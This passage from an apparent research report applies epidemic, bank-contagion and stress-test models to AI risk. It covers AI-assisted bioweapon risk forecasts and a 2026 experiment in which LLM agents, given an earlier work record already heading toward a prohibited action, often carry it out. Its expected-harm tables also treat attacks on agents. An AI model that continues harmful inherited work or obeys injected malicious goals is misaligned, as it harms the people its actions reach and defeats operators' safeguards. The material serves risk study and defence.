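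The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Some of the difference comes from rounding. The share who could overcome other obstacles, for instance, is 33% in the summary and 26% in the main text for the two larger groups. Both tables label this share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

Even when the entries are exact, their product may not match the simulated median. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each has a median of 2, but the median of their product is 9, not the 4 you get by multiplying the medians.

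The death figures are also medians, which makes the phrase "expected deaths" misleading. If the results follow a lognormal distribution with the intervals above, the mean is about four times the median in both cases. A decision-maker comparing this risk with others by mean deaths should use the higher number, for the same reason that the NRC uses the mean core damage frequency.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft that contained Righetti's numbers. Some individual ranges did not overlap. The specialists also disagreed with Righetti about the model's components. They thought AI would raise the number of capable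 people from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas in Righetti's simulation it rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

In a further scenario, where AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti estimates a yearly risk of 1.3% and 52,000 expected deaths. Most of the increase in expected deaths comes from the assumption that each epidemic would be four times as deadly.

### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) directly asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

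Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that AI had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those participants had forecast.

The risk was not necessarily 1.5% once AI had passed the test. Later in 2025, after it had passed, another panel of 77 forecasters again gave a median of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The panels and questions differed slightly, but the result suggests that people do not always apply their own conditional forecasts once the condition is met. They may decide that the test was less informative than they had thought.

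The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports specialists' risk estimates with and without safeguards. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the leading models' parameters private and prevented users from bypassing safeguards, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By the specialists' estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The estimates do not show how well the measures would work if people could download equally capable models and remove the safeguards.

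These forecasts are not directly comparable with Righetti's because the institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents and state attacks, which Righetti excludes, but requires ten times as many deaths. The similarity between the baselines, 0.3% and 0.15%, is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti's laboratory threshold requires a randomised trial, and researchers have since run a similar one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters.

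Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the approximate 95% interval for the effect of AI is wide, from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7. This range excludes the 10-point increase in Righetti's threshold, but only for these tasks and models. Most of the participants were also undergraduates, and they had less than the three months specified in the threshold.

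The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further through most of the procedures, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. In a combined analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Computer-based tests had suggested that AI would help novices much more than it did in the trial. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI matched or outperformed experts on computer-based biology tasks. A good answer does not give a novice the manual skill to carry it out, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, the models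 used in the trial are now more than a year old, and a newer model might help more.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 forecasters' median predictions were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

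Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half did not change their estimate and nine raised it. If a future trial found that 25% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, a little over twice the original figure. Righetti's model, by contrast, gives a sevenfold increase for a smaller gain in skill.

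Part of this difference comes from the definitions. If much of the forecasters' 0.3% comes from laboratory accidents and states, helping novices would not increase that part. The estimates of added risk are closer, at 0.4 percentage points for the forecasters and 0.9 for Righetti.

### Attackers have no fixed rate

Critics can object that these estimates all treat attacks like spillovers from animals, even though attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences. Madhav and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their simulation because including them would require modelling what terrorist organisations can do and how they plan.

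Righetti acknowledges that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported attack with a virus could inspire imitators, although COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. The estimated share of capable biologists who would attempt a biological attack in a given year has a 90% interval from 0.03 to 3 per million.

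A correct average rate can still mislead. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% in nine years out of ten, and 20% in the tenth because of a wave of imitation. The average is 2.9%, which is almost three times the actual chance in most years and about a seventh of it in the year when defences matter most.

Ratios are less affected by errors in the estimated number of attackers. If the true number of people willing to attack is ten times Righetti's estimate in every group, the risks before and after AI are both about ten times higher, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. A developer could use the ratio to judge whether a model makes attacks much easier without knowing how many attackers there are. Nuclear analysts also rely on shared errors cancelling out when they compare a plant's risk before and after a change.

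But the cancellation fails if AI also changes how many people try. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their willingness to attack, to 1 per million, leaves it below 33,000. Raising both brings the median above 100,000. Safeguards can also change behaviour, since an attacker who cannot get help with a virus may choose a bomb or a chemical instead. The drop in biological risk would then overstate the number of lives saved.

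The objection therefore applies most strongly to the yearly probabilities, which are better read as conditional on an assumed number of attackers. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence about that number than researchers who use public sources, but even they would have to update it as motives change.

### Lessons from pandemic planning

The Center for Global Development suggests planning hospitals, stockpiles and vaccine production for a pandemic of a chosen rarity, the way engineers design levees for floods. According to the exceedance curve, a country that prepares for a 1-in-100-year pandemic instead of a 1-in-50-year one must plan for a global toll of 68 million deaths instead of 35 million. No comparable curve exists for AI-assisted attacks, but planners could still choose an attack size and test whether their defences would cope.

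Madhav and colleagues also recommend giving probabilities for longer periods, because officials tend to dismiss small yearly figures. A yearly chance of 4.2% becomes 35% over ten years and 66% over 25. Righetti's 1.05% becomes 10% over ten years. These conversions assume that the yearly risk stays constant, which is doubtful for pandemics and more so for AI.

Governments often spend heavily after an epidemic and then lose interest, a cycle that Madhav and colleagues call "panic and neglect". Capability thresholds could help avoid this cycle in AI because they commit developers to act before a disaster. The virology test shows that the safeguards must be ready early, since a developer that had relied on the forecasts would have expected to have until after 2030 to prepare them.

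Planners also have to weigh the risk of attacks against the risk of natural pandemics. Righetti's median estimate of 14,000 deaths a year with AI is less than 1% of the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues expect from natural respiratory pandemics. Even an average four times the median would be only about 2%. Righetti concludes that crossing the thresholds would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction, and warns that the estimate covers only one kind of attacker.

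Disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would reduce deaths whether an outbreak began with an animal, an accident or an attack, so their value does not depend on knowing how many people want to cause an epidemic. The case for safeguards on AI models and for screening orders of genetic material depends much more on that number, but these measures can stop an attack before anyone is infected.

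## Contagion models for networks of AI agents

An outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and can keep growing if each causes more than one. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a small difference around this threshold helped make one pandemic much deadlier than another. Economists use the same threshold for bank failures that cause further bank failures, and in 2026 researchers applied it to AI agents that pick up unsafe behaviour from one another. Contagion differs from a shared flaw, which can make many systems fail without any of them affecting another.

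### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, derives it for a population in which everyone else can still catch the disease:

*R* = contacts during the infectious period × chance of transmission per contact

Someone who is infectious for five days and meets four people a day has 20 contacts. *R* is 0.8 if each contact has a 4% chance of passing on the disease, and 1.2 if the chance is 6%. Brouwer gives values close to 1 for seasonal influenza and 12 to 18 for measles.

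One case leads on average to *R* cases in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first case, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

When *R* is above 1, each term is larger than the one before, and the sum has no limit.

| Round | New cases, *R* = 0.8 | Total so far | New cases, *R* = 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
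| 5 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 38 | 225 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 5.0 | 9,100 | 54,600 |

At *R* = 0.8, the average outbreak has five cases, but most are smaller. In the standard model, 56% end with the first case, and a few long chains raise the average. The average rises steeply near the threshold of *R* = 1, to 10 cases at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. So an analyst who can't tell whether *R* is 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't know whether to expect ten cases or an epidemic.

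Even above the threshold, an outbreak may die out by chance. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give the probability as 1/*R*^*n* for an outbreak that starts with *n* cases. At *R* = 1.2, that is 83% for one initial case and 16% for ten. An outbreak is more likely to die out if some people infect many more others than most do. Suppose one person in 100 infects 120 others and the rest infect nobody. *R* is still 1.2, but more than 99% of outbreaks that start with one person die out.

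Every real outbreak eventually stops growing because it runs out of people to infect. Each case infects fewer people as the immune share of the population rises, and growth stops once that share reaches 1 − 1/*R*, or 17% at *R* = 1.2. Brouwer puts the vaccination coverage needed for measles at 95% or more.

### Default cascades between banks

Banks lend to one another, so when one defaults, its creditors may be unable to pay their own debts. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) showed how to calculate what each bank pays. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Since each bank's money includes what other banks pay it, the analyst has to solve for all the payments together.

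Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C $90 million, and C owes A $40 million. A had other assets of $70 million but has just lost $40 million of them, and B and C have no other assets. The analyst starts by assuming that everyone pays in full. A then has $70 million, made up of its remaining $30 million and $40 million from C, so it cannot pay B in full. It pays B $70 million, which leaves B unable to pay C in full. C can still pay its $40 million out of the $70 million it receives from B, so the cascade stops there. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The order of the defaults also shows how exposed each bank is, since A fails because of its own loss and B fails only because A did.

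In this example, the defaults spread A's loss without adding to it, and the three banks' owners lose $40 million in total. In a real crisis, creditors may recover very little from a failed bank, at least at first. *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) studies such cascades and describes financial systems as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens.

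Gai and Kapadia's 2008 draft describes a simulation of 1,000 identical banks. Each has lent 20% of its assets to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers, and has capital worth 4% of its assets. When a bank fails, its creditors lose everything they lent it. A bank that has lent to four others loses 5% of its assets if one of them fails, so it fails too. A bank that has lent to ten others loses only 2% and survives, but it would fail if three of them did, because it would lose 6%.

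Like a disease, a cascade can spread through the whole system if each failure causes more than one other on average. Adding links at first makes this more likely, because failures have more ways to spread. Beyond a certain point, more links make it less likely, because each bank depends less on any single borrower. In Gai and Kapadia's model, when banks had three or four links on average, about 80% of initial failures led to a cascade (defined as the failure of more than 5% of all banks). With more than eight links, at most 5 in 1,000 initial failures did, but each of those cascades brought down every bank.

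Such a system could easily have a reassuring record. Even if 5 in 1,000 bank failures set off a cascade, there is a 61% chance that 100 separate failures would cause none. Gai and Kapadia conclude that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future resilience.

Whether more connections limit the damage also depends on the size of the shock. Suppose a bank fails and its creditors have $5 million of capital each. If they lose $40 million in total, split equally, two creditors would lose $20 million each and both fail, while ten would lose $4 million each and all survive. If they lose $60 million, ten creditors would lose $6 million each and all fail, so there would be ten failures instead of two. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* finds the same reversal in a general model, where dense connections make the system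 more stable when shocks are small but spread the damage when shocks are large.

Gai and Kapadia point out two ways that financial contagion differs from most disease models. First, a bank that has already lost money on one borrower is more likely to fail when a second defaults, whereas a person's chance of catching a disease from one contact in those models does not depend on the health of their other contacts. Second, more contacts only help a disease spread, but lending to more borrowers also diversifies a bank's risk.

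### How unsafe behaviour starts and spreads

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent published an epidemic model of AI agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. It treats each session, meaning one running agent with its own task and history, as a potential case. Unsafe behaviour spreads when one agent reads another's plans or unfinished work and carries on with them. The underlying language models do not change. A session recovers when the agent corrects itself or when an operator isolates or resets it.

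Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so an outbreak might not run out of agents to affect. In the simplest model where agents can be affected again as soon as they recover, an *R* of 1.2 would keep about 17% of them affected at any time.

Wu and colleagues separate the chance that an agent starts unsafe behaviour on its own from the chance that it adopts such behaviour from another agent. If each decision has a probability *p* of starting it, the chance of at least one start in *M* independent decisions is

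1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one start is 63% over a million decisions and 95% over three million. A company with 10,000 agents that each make 100 decisions a day would reach a million decisions in a day.

The formula is less accurate when agents share prompts or model versions, because they may then fail at the same time. Suppose the million decisions come in 1,000 batches, and each batch has a one-in-a-million chance that all of its 1,000 decisions go wrong. Each decision is as risky as before, but the chance of at least one start falls from 63% to 0.1%. However, a failed batch produces 1,000 starts at once, and at *R* = 1.2 an outbreak that large would almost certainly not die out by chance.

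How far a behaviour spreads after one agent adopts it depends on *R*, the number of agents that receive an affected agent's work before that agent recovers, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour and passes it on. With four recipients, *R* is 0.8 if that chance is 20% and 1.2 if it is 30%.

Suppose a network averages one start a day. At *R* = 0.8, about five sessions a day would be affected. Halving the rate of starts would reduce this to 2.5, and halving the chance of adoption would reduce it to 1.7. At *R* = 1.2, one start in six leads to a large outbreak, so the first would come after about six days on average. Halving the rate of starts would only delay it to about 12 days, while cutting the chance of adoption from 30% to below 25% would bring *R* below 1. A developer that measures only how often its agents misbehave on their own could therefore miss how readily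 the misbehaviour spreads, which matters more.

In a network that mixes different models, *R* depends on how many new cases each type of agent causes among every type, including its own. Suppose an affected agent of type A causes three new cases on average, all among type B agents, and an affected type B agent causes 0.48, all among type A. Two rounds multiply the number of cases by 1.44, so *R* is √1.44, or 1.2. Testing either type only with copies of itself would show no spread.

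Wu and colleagues assume that each contact has an independent chance of passing on the behaviour, as in a standard disease model. If agents are more easily swayed once several others have adopted the behaviour, they would resemble the banks in Gai and Kapadia's model, and a network that withstands one initial case could still fail if there are several. Links between agents can also protect the network, since agents may notice and correct one another's mistakes.

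### An experiment with 20 scenarios

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents adopt unsafe behaviour after exposure to it. They built 20 scenarios based on administrative and technical work, such as approving a refund or handling patient data. In each, the agent could take a specific prohibited action or resolve the case safely, and a protected log recorded what it did.

Each agent faced every scenario in three versions. It received a legitimate task in the normal version and a malicious request in the direct version. In the exposure version, it received a record of earlier work that included the same malicious request and was already heading towards the prohibited action, and its only new instruction was to continue. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the prohibited action.

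| Model | Normal task | Direct request | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models rarely or never caused harm in normal runs but often did after exposure. Exposure also had more effect than a direct request, though the evidence for this is weaker. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios were safe under a direct request but harmful after exposure, and none showed the reverse. For GLM-5.3, seven did and none showed the reverse. Both results are unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen obeyed almost every direct request, so exposure could hardly increase the harm further. A model's record of refusing malicious requests may therefore overstate how well it would resist the same goal in a colleague's unfinished work.

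The normal runs provide little evidence about how often unsafe behaviour starts. Each model ran each scenario once, and 20 runs without harm give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the starting probability, which could be one in ten or one in a million.

The exposure was also artificial. A single Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote all the records, and each agent saw them as its own preceding work. Messages that agents exchange naturally may be less complete or carry less authority. When Wu and colleagues cut the records short, GLM-5.3-flash caused harm in 5% to 20% of runs, and DeepSeek in none. But DeepSeek did not resolve any of those 60 cases safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left 38 unresolved, so a run without harm does not show that the agent recovered.

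No agent in the experiment passed its work on to a third agent. If the adoption rates of 40% to 95% held in a real network, and every agent that adopted the behaviour also passed it on, *R* would exceed 1 once each affected agent reached more than about 1.1 to 2.5 others, depending on the adoption rate. Wu and colleagues warn against reading *R* directly from these results, because an agent can take a harmful action without influencing anyone. They do not estimate *R* for any real deployment, which would require measuring starts, contacts, adoption and recovery in the same network.

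### Estimating spread in a real network

Assumed inputs are a poor substitute for those measurements. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a slower process, in which AI-written text enters training data and degrades later models, which then produce more such text. *R* is above 1 in all three of the paper's scenarios, ranging from 1.1 in the optimistic one to 6.6 in the pessimistic one, but Wang describes the scenarios as illustrations, not measurements. To stop the spread, people would have to reduce both kinds of transmission by 9% in the optimistic scenario and 85% in the pessimistic one.

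Another approach is to measure how individual agents respond to errors and calculate the effect on the whole network. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried this with ordinary mistakes in teams of agents that answer factual questions. They arranged the teams in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote. A factual error in one agent's input reduced the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the input shared by all agents reduced it by 16 to 27 points. Shared exposure therefore did much more damage in these teams than one agent misleading the others.

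Yu and colleagues then predicted how strongly each team would respond to an error by combining the measured responses of its members. The predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual responses, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections between agents. But the predictions were much more accurate about the order of the cases than about the size of the effect. A developer can use a ranking to find the safest arrangement, but not to tell whether *R* is 0.9 or 1.1.

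Epidemiologists can also estimate *R* from the sizes of small outbreaks. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (2013) deals with diseases such as Nipah virus, which pass between people in short chains that always die out. Rearranging the formula for average outbreak size gives *R* = 1 − 1/(average size). If a developer finds 100 chains with 500 affected agents in total, the average size is 5 and *R* is about 0.8. About 56 of those chains would consist of a single agent, and if the developer missed half of them, the estimate would be too high, at 0.85.

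The developer must also know which agents influenced which. If 100 agents misbehave because they all read the same faulty instruction, *R* is zero. If one agent misbehaved first and the other 99 copied it or one another, *R* is about 0.99. The number of agents involved in an incident, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is not enough to tell these cases apart. Wu and colleagues propose experiments that track what each agent reads and what it does next, while varying the connections and the defences.

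Even a good estimate of *R* may become outdated. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that needed several mutations before it could spread well between people, and the last one provided almost all of the benefit. In one simulation, the virus entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of those outbreaks had exceeded two cases. An update to a model, or a new connection between two groups of agents, could raise *R* above 1 just as abruptly, without larger outbreaks beforehand as a warning.

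## Shared exposure and stress tests from financial regulation

A flaw in a language model reaches every company that uses it, just as a fall in house prices hurts every mortgage lender at once. Banking regulators estimate the losses from such shared exposures and use stress tests to check how banks would cope with an imagined crisis. Economists have started to adapt these methods to AI agents, and other researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes.

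### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is the loss that a bank should exceed only in a chosen share of cases. If a bank's 95% value at risk over a year is $18 million, it has at most a 5% chance of losing more than that. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The table compares two invented portfolios, each with 100 equally likely outcomes for the year.

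| Portfolio | Sixth-worst loss, or 95% value at risk ($ million) | Five worst losses ($ million) | Expected shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 24 |
| B | 18 | 20, 30, 50, 100, 300 | 100 |

Value at risk is the same for both portfolios because it depends only on where the worst 5% begins. Expected shortfall is about four times as high for B.

Value at risk can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose each of two loans independently has a 4% chance of losing $10 million. Each loan alone has a 95% value at risk of zero, because a loss is less than 5% likely. But the chance that at least one of them defaults is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is $10 million. Expected shortfall avoids this problem, because it is $8 million for each loan and $10.3 million for the pair, which is less than the $16 million sum.

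### One firm's part in a crisis

Neither measure shows how much a single firm adds to the danger for everyone else. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, which is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular firm is in distress. Analysts usually subtract the system's value at risk when that firm is in its normal state. If the two figures are $160 billion and $100 billion, the difference is $60 billion.

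That difference does not prove that the firm causes the losses. A small mortgage lender could have a high CoVaR simply because falling house prices hurt it and the large banks at the same time.

SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe market fall. Suppose a bank has debts of $90 billion and shares worth $10 billion, and needs capital equal to 8% of its assets. If a crash halved the value of its shares, the bank would have $5 billion of capital and $95 billion of assets. It would need $7.6 billion of capital, so its SRISK is $2.6 billion. The sum of all firms' shortfalls roughly estimates what a rescue might cost.

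Both measures rely on share prices, which are available for every trading day. An AI counterpart of CoVaR might estimate how many tasks fail across an economy when one company's model fails. That would require failure records from many companies over the same period, including some from days when a major model was faulty.

### The single-factor model

Suppose a bank has made 10,000 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default within a year. If defaults were independent, the default rate would exceed about 1.3% only once in a thousand years. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so the true once-in-a-thousand-years rate is much higher.

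The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, uses a model that links all borrowers through a single factor. Each company's assets change in value by

√ρ × *F* + √(1 − ρ) × *ε*

Here *F* is the state of the economy, which is the same for every company, and *ε* is the company's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve, and so does their weighted sum. The correlation ρ determines the economy's weight in that sum. A company defaults if the sum falls below a threshold. For a 1% default probability, the threshold is −2.326, because 1% of the area under a standard bell curve lies below that point.

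In a year when the economy is at *F*, a company defaults if its own luck is below (−2.326 − √ρ × *F*)/√(1 − ρ). In a very large portfolio of small loans, individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is simply the probability of luck that bad. To find the default rate that the bank should exceed only once in a thousand years, the analyst sets *F* to its one-in-a-thousand low, −3.090. With a correlation of 0.2, the default rate is

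N[(−2.326 + 0.4472 × 3.090)/0.8944] = N(−1.056) ≈ 14.6%

where N gives the area of the bell curve below a point. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the correlation.

| Correlation | Default rate in a one-in-a-thousand year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.04 (Basel value for credit cards) | 4.1% |
| 0.12 (lowest Basel value for large companies) | 9.0% |
| 0.20 | 14.6% |
| 0.24 (highest Basel value for large companies) | 17.6% |

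*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) defines a bank's expected loss as the probability of default times the share of a loan lost in a default times the amount owed. For $10 billion of one-year loans with a 1% default probability and a 40% loss rate, the expected loss is $40 million a year, which the bank should cover from interest and provisions. In a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years, the bank would lose about $580 million, and capital has to cover the difference of about $540 million.

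The Committee chose such a high confidence level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. It chose a single factor because it wanted the capital for each loan to depend only on that loan. The formula therefore adds no capital when a bank lends to only one industry, and supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately. A safety rule applied to one AI deployment at a time would have the same gap, since its requirements for a hospital would be the same whether or not every other hospital used the same model.

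### Why calm periods misled banks

Before the 2008 crisis, many banks estimated value at risk from the previous few years of market prices, which had been unusually calm. Suppose a bank's daily results have a standard deviation of $1 million in calm markets. Its 99% value at risk is then $2.33 million, and it should lose more than that on two or three of the year's 250 trading days. If a crisis raises the standard deviation to $4 million, the bank will lose more than $2.33 million on about 70 days a year. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, described price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. If price moves followed a bell curve, even one of eight standard deviations would be unlikely in a period as long as the age of the universe. Either the estimated standard deviations were wrong, or price moves did not follow a bell curve, or both.

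Modellers also assumed that mortgages in different regions would mostly default independently, because US house prices had not fallen nationwide for decades. When prices fell almost everywhere, defaults rose together. Value at risk did not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so securities with a small chance of a huge loss could look safe.

The measure also affected the markets it described. Low measured risk in calm years let banks borrow more and buy more assets. When markets became volatile, measured risk rose at many banks at once, and those that sold assets to reduce it pushed prices down further.

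The Basel Committee later required banks to also calculate value at risk using data from a period of severe stress. For trading losses, it then replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall. Both changes still depend on data from a past crisis, and AI developers have no past AI catastrophe to draw on.

### Expected harm from an agent

Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the banking formulas to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's. Its numbers are illustrative, and none comes from a real deployment.

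They replace expected loss with expected harm, the product of three factors:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of harmful action covers a whole session, so it rises with the number of steps the agent takes. Severity is the size of the damage times the share that nobody reverses. To reverse damage, someone must detect it in time and then repair it, so the probability of reversal is the product of the probabilities of those two steps. Blast radius is how much the agent can reach, such as the number of accounts it can change.

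The table applies the formula to a 12-step session, using values from their simulation and assuming damage of $1,000 at the agent's ordinary reach.

| Banking factor | Agent factor | Ordinary session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability | Probability of harmful action | 4.7% (0.4% per step) | 91% (18% per step) |
| Loss rate | Share of damage not reversed | 15% | 75% |
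| Exposure | Blast radius, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected loss | Expected harm | $7 | $1,700 |

An attack worsens all three factors at once, a pattern that bankers call wrong-way risk. The full simulation covered 500,000 customer-service sessions, 3% of which involved attackers. Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A developer that measured each factor separately, mostly in ordinary use, would make the same mistake as the banks that relied on data from calm markets.

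Whether safeguards appear sufficient also depends on the risk measure. Without safeguards, the simulated 99% value at risk was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall about $166,000. Adding safeguards brought value at risk below an acceptable limit of $2,500, but expected shortfall never fell that far because it still included a few large, irreversible payments.

### A fleet that shares one model

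An insurer with many independent customers can closely predict its average claim. A company with thousands of AI agents could likewise predict its average loss per agent if the agents failed independently. But Nagaraj and Lee show that when agents share a model, the risk per agent cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are.

Suppose each agent's own errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average in a given period. There is also a 3% chance of a shared shock, such as a faulty model update, which adds 1 unit for every agent. Expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15, so the worst 5% of periods include every period with a shock. Three fifths of those worst periods have harm of 1.15 per agent and the rest have 0.15, for an average of 0.75. In general,

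expected shortfall per agent → *M* × *p*/(1 − τ) + μ

where *M* is the harm from the shock, *p* its probability, τ the confidence level and μ the average harm from an agent's own errors. The formula applies when *p* is no larger than 1 − τ. The number of agents does not appear in it, and a simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. If there were no shared shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

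In a separate simulation, a single agent needs $2,245 of cover at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 agents, the cover needed per agent falls to $153 if the agents are independent, but only to $782 if they share a model.

The floor follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock hits every agent equally. The theorem shows that adding agents cannot remove this risk, but it does not estimate how likely such a shock is. A company can lower the floor by exposing fewer agents at once. If it installs an update on a tenth of its agents first and catches the fault there, the average harm from the shock falls from 1 to 0.1 and the floor falls from 0.75 to 0.21.

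Using separate models may not remove the floor either. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents with nothing in common except that they respond to one another. Each agent adds 10% of its peers' average harm to its own in normal periods, and 60% in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm is 0.17 in normal periods and 0.375 in stressful ones, and expected shortfall stays at 0.29 in a fleet of any size.

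The assumption that agents defer to one another more under stress is a conjecture, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd. Nobody had yet tested whether stress has the same effect.

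### Harm that capital cannot absorb

Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because a bank measures its losses in money, a dollar of capital can offset a dollar of loss from any source, and money that arrives later can make up for an earlier loss. An agent might leak medical records and also make an unauthorised payment, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms in the same unit. Agents rely on safeguards instead of capital, but one kind of safeguard cannot replace another. For example, backups can restore a deleted file, but no backup or other reserve can make leaked records secret again.

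The paper concludes that only prevention works against irreversible harm, for example never giving an agent permission to make large payments. Its supporting calculation assumes a 0.59% chance per session of an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Sessions with such losses would make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss across that worst 1% would be at least 59% of $50,000, or about $30,000. This is far above the $2,500 limit, and detecting or repairing other damage does not lower it.

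The proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an action before it happens, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion is weaker if reviewers can. In their simulation, irreversible losses alone produce an expected shortfall of about $148,000, so reviewers would have to block more than 98% of the actions that cause them to meet the limit. Ordinary monitoring might not block that many, but requiring a person to approve every large payment might. Capital also still has a role, since a developer with large reserves can at least compensate people for harm that has a price. The argument is strongest for deaths and lost secrets.

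### Their comparison of banking and AI

Nagaraj and Lee list which parts of bank risk management carry over to AI agents. The table condenses their list.

| Banking practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Carries over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent challenge of models | Independent teams that attack the system | Partly | Real attackers adapt |
| Separate builders, risk staff and auditors | The same | Yes | |
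| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes | |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the system's design and safeguards | Yes | |
| Continuous monitoring | Activity logs and checks after model updates | Partly | Conditions change, and models may recognise tests |
| Models that produce estimates | Agents that take actions | No | The harm comes from the action, not from an inaccurate number |
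| Expected loss formula | Expected harm formula | In structure | The factors worsen together |
| Default probability | Probability of harmful action | Partly | Few past cases, and conditions change |
| Loss rate | Severity | Partly | Depends on detection and repair |
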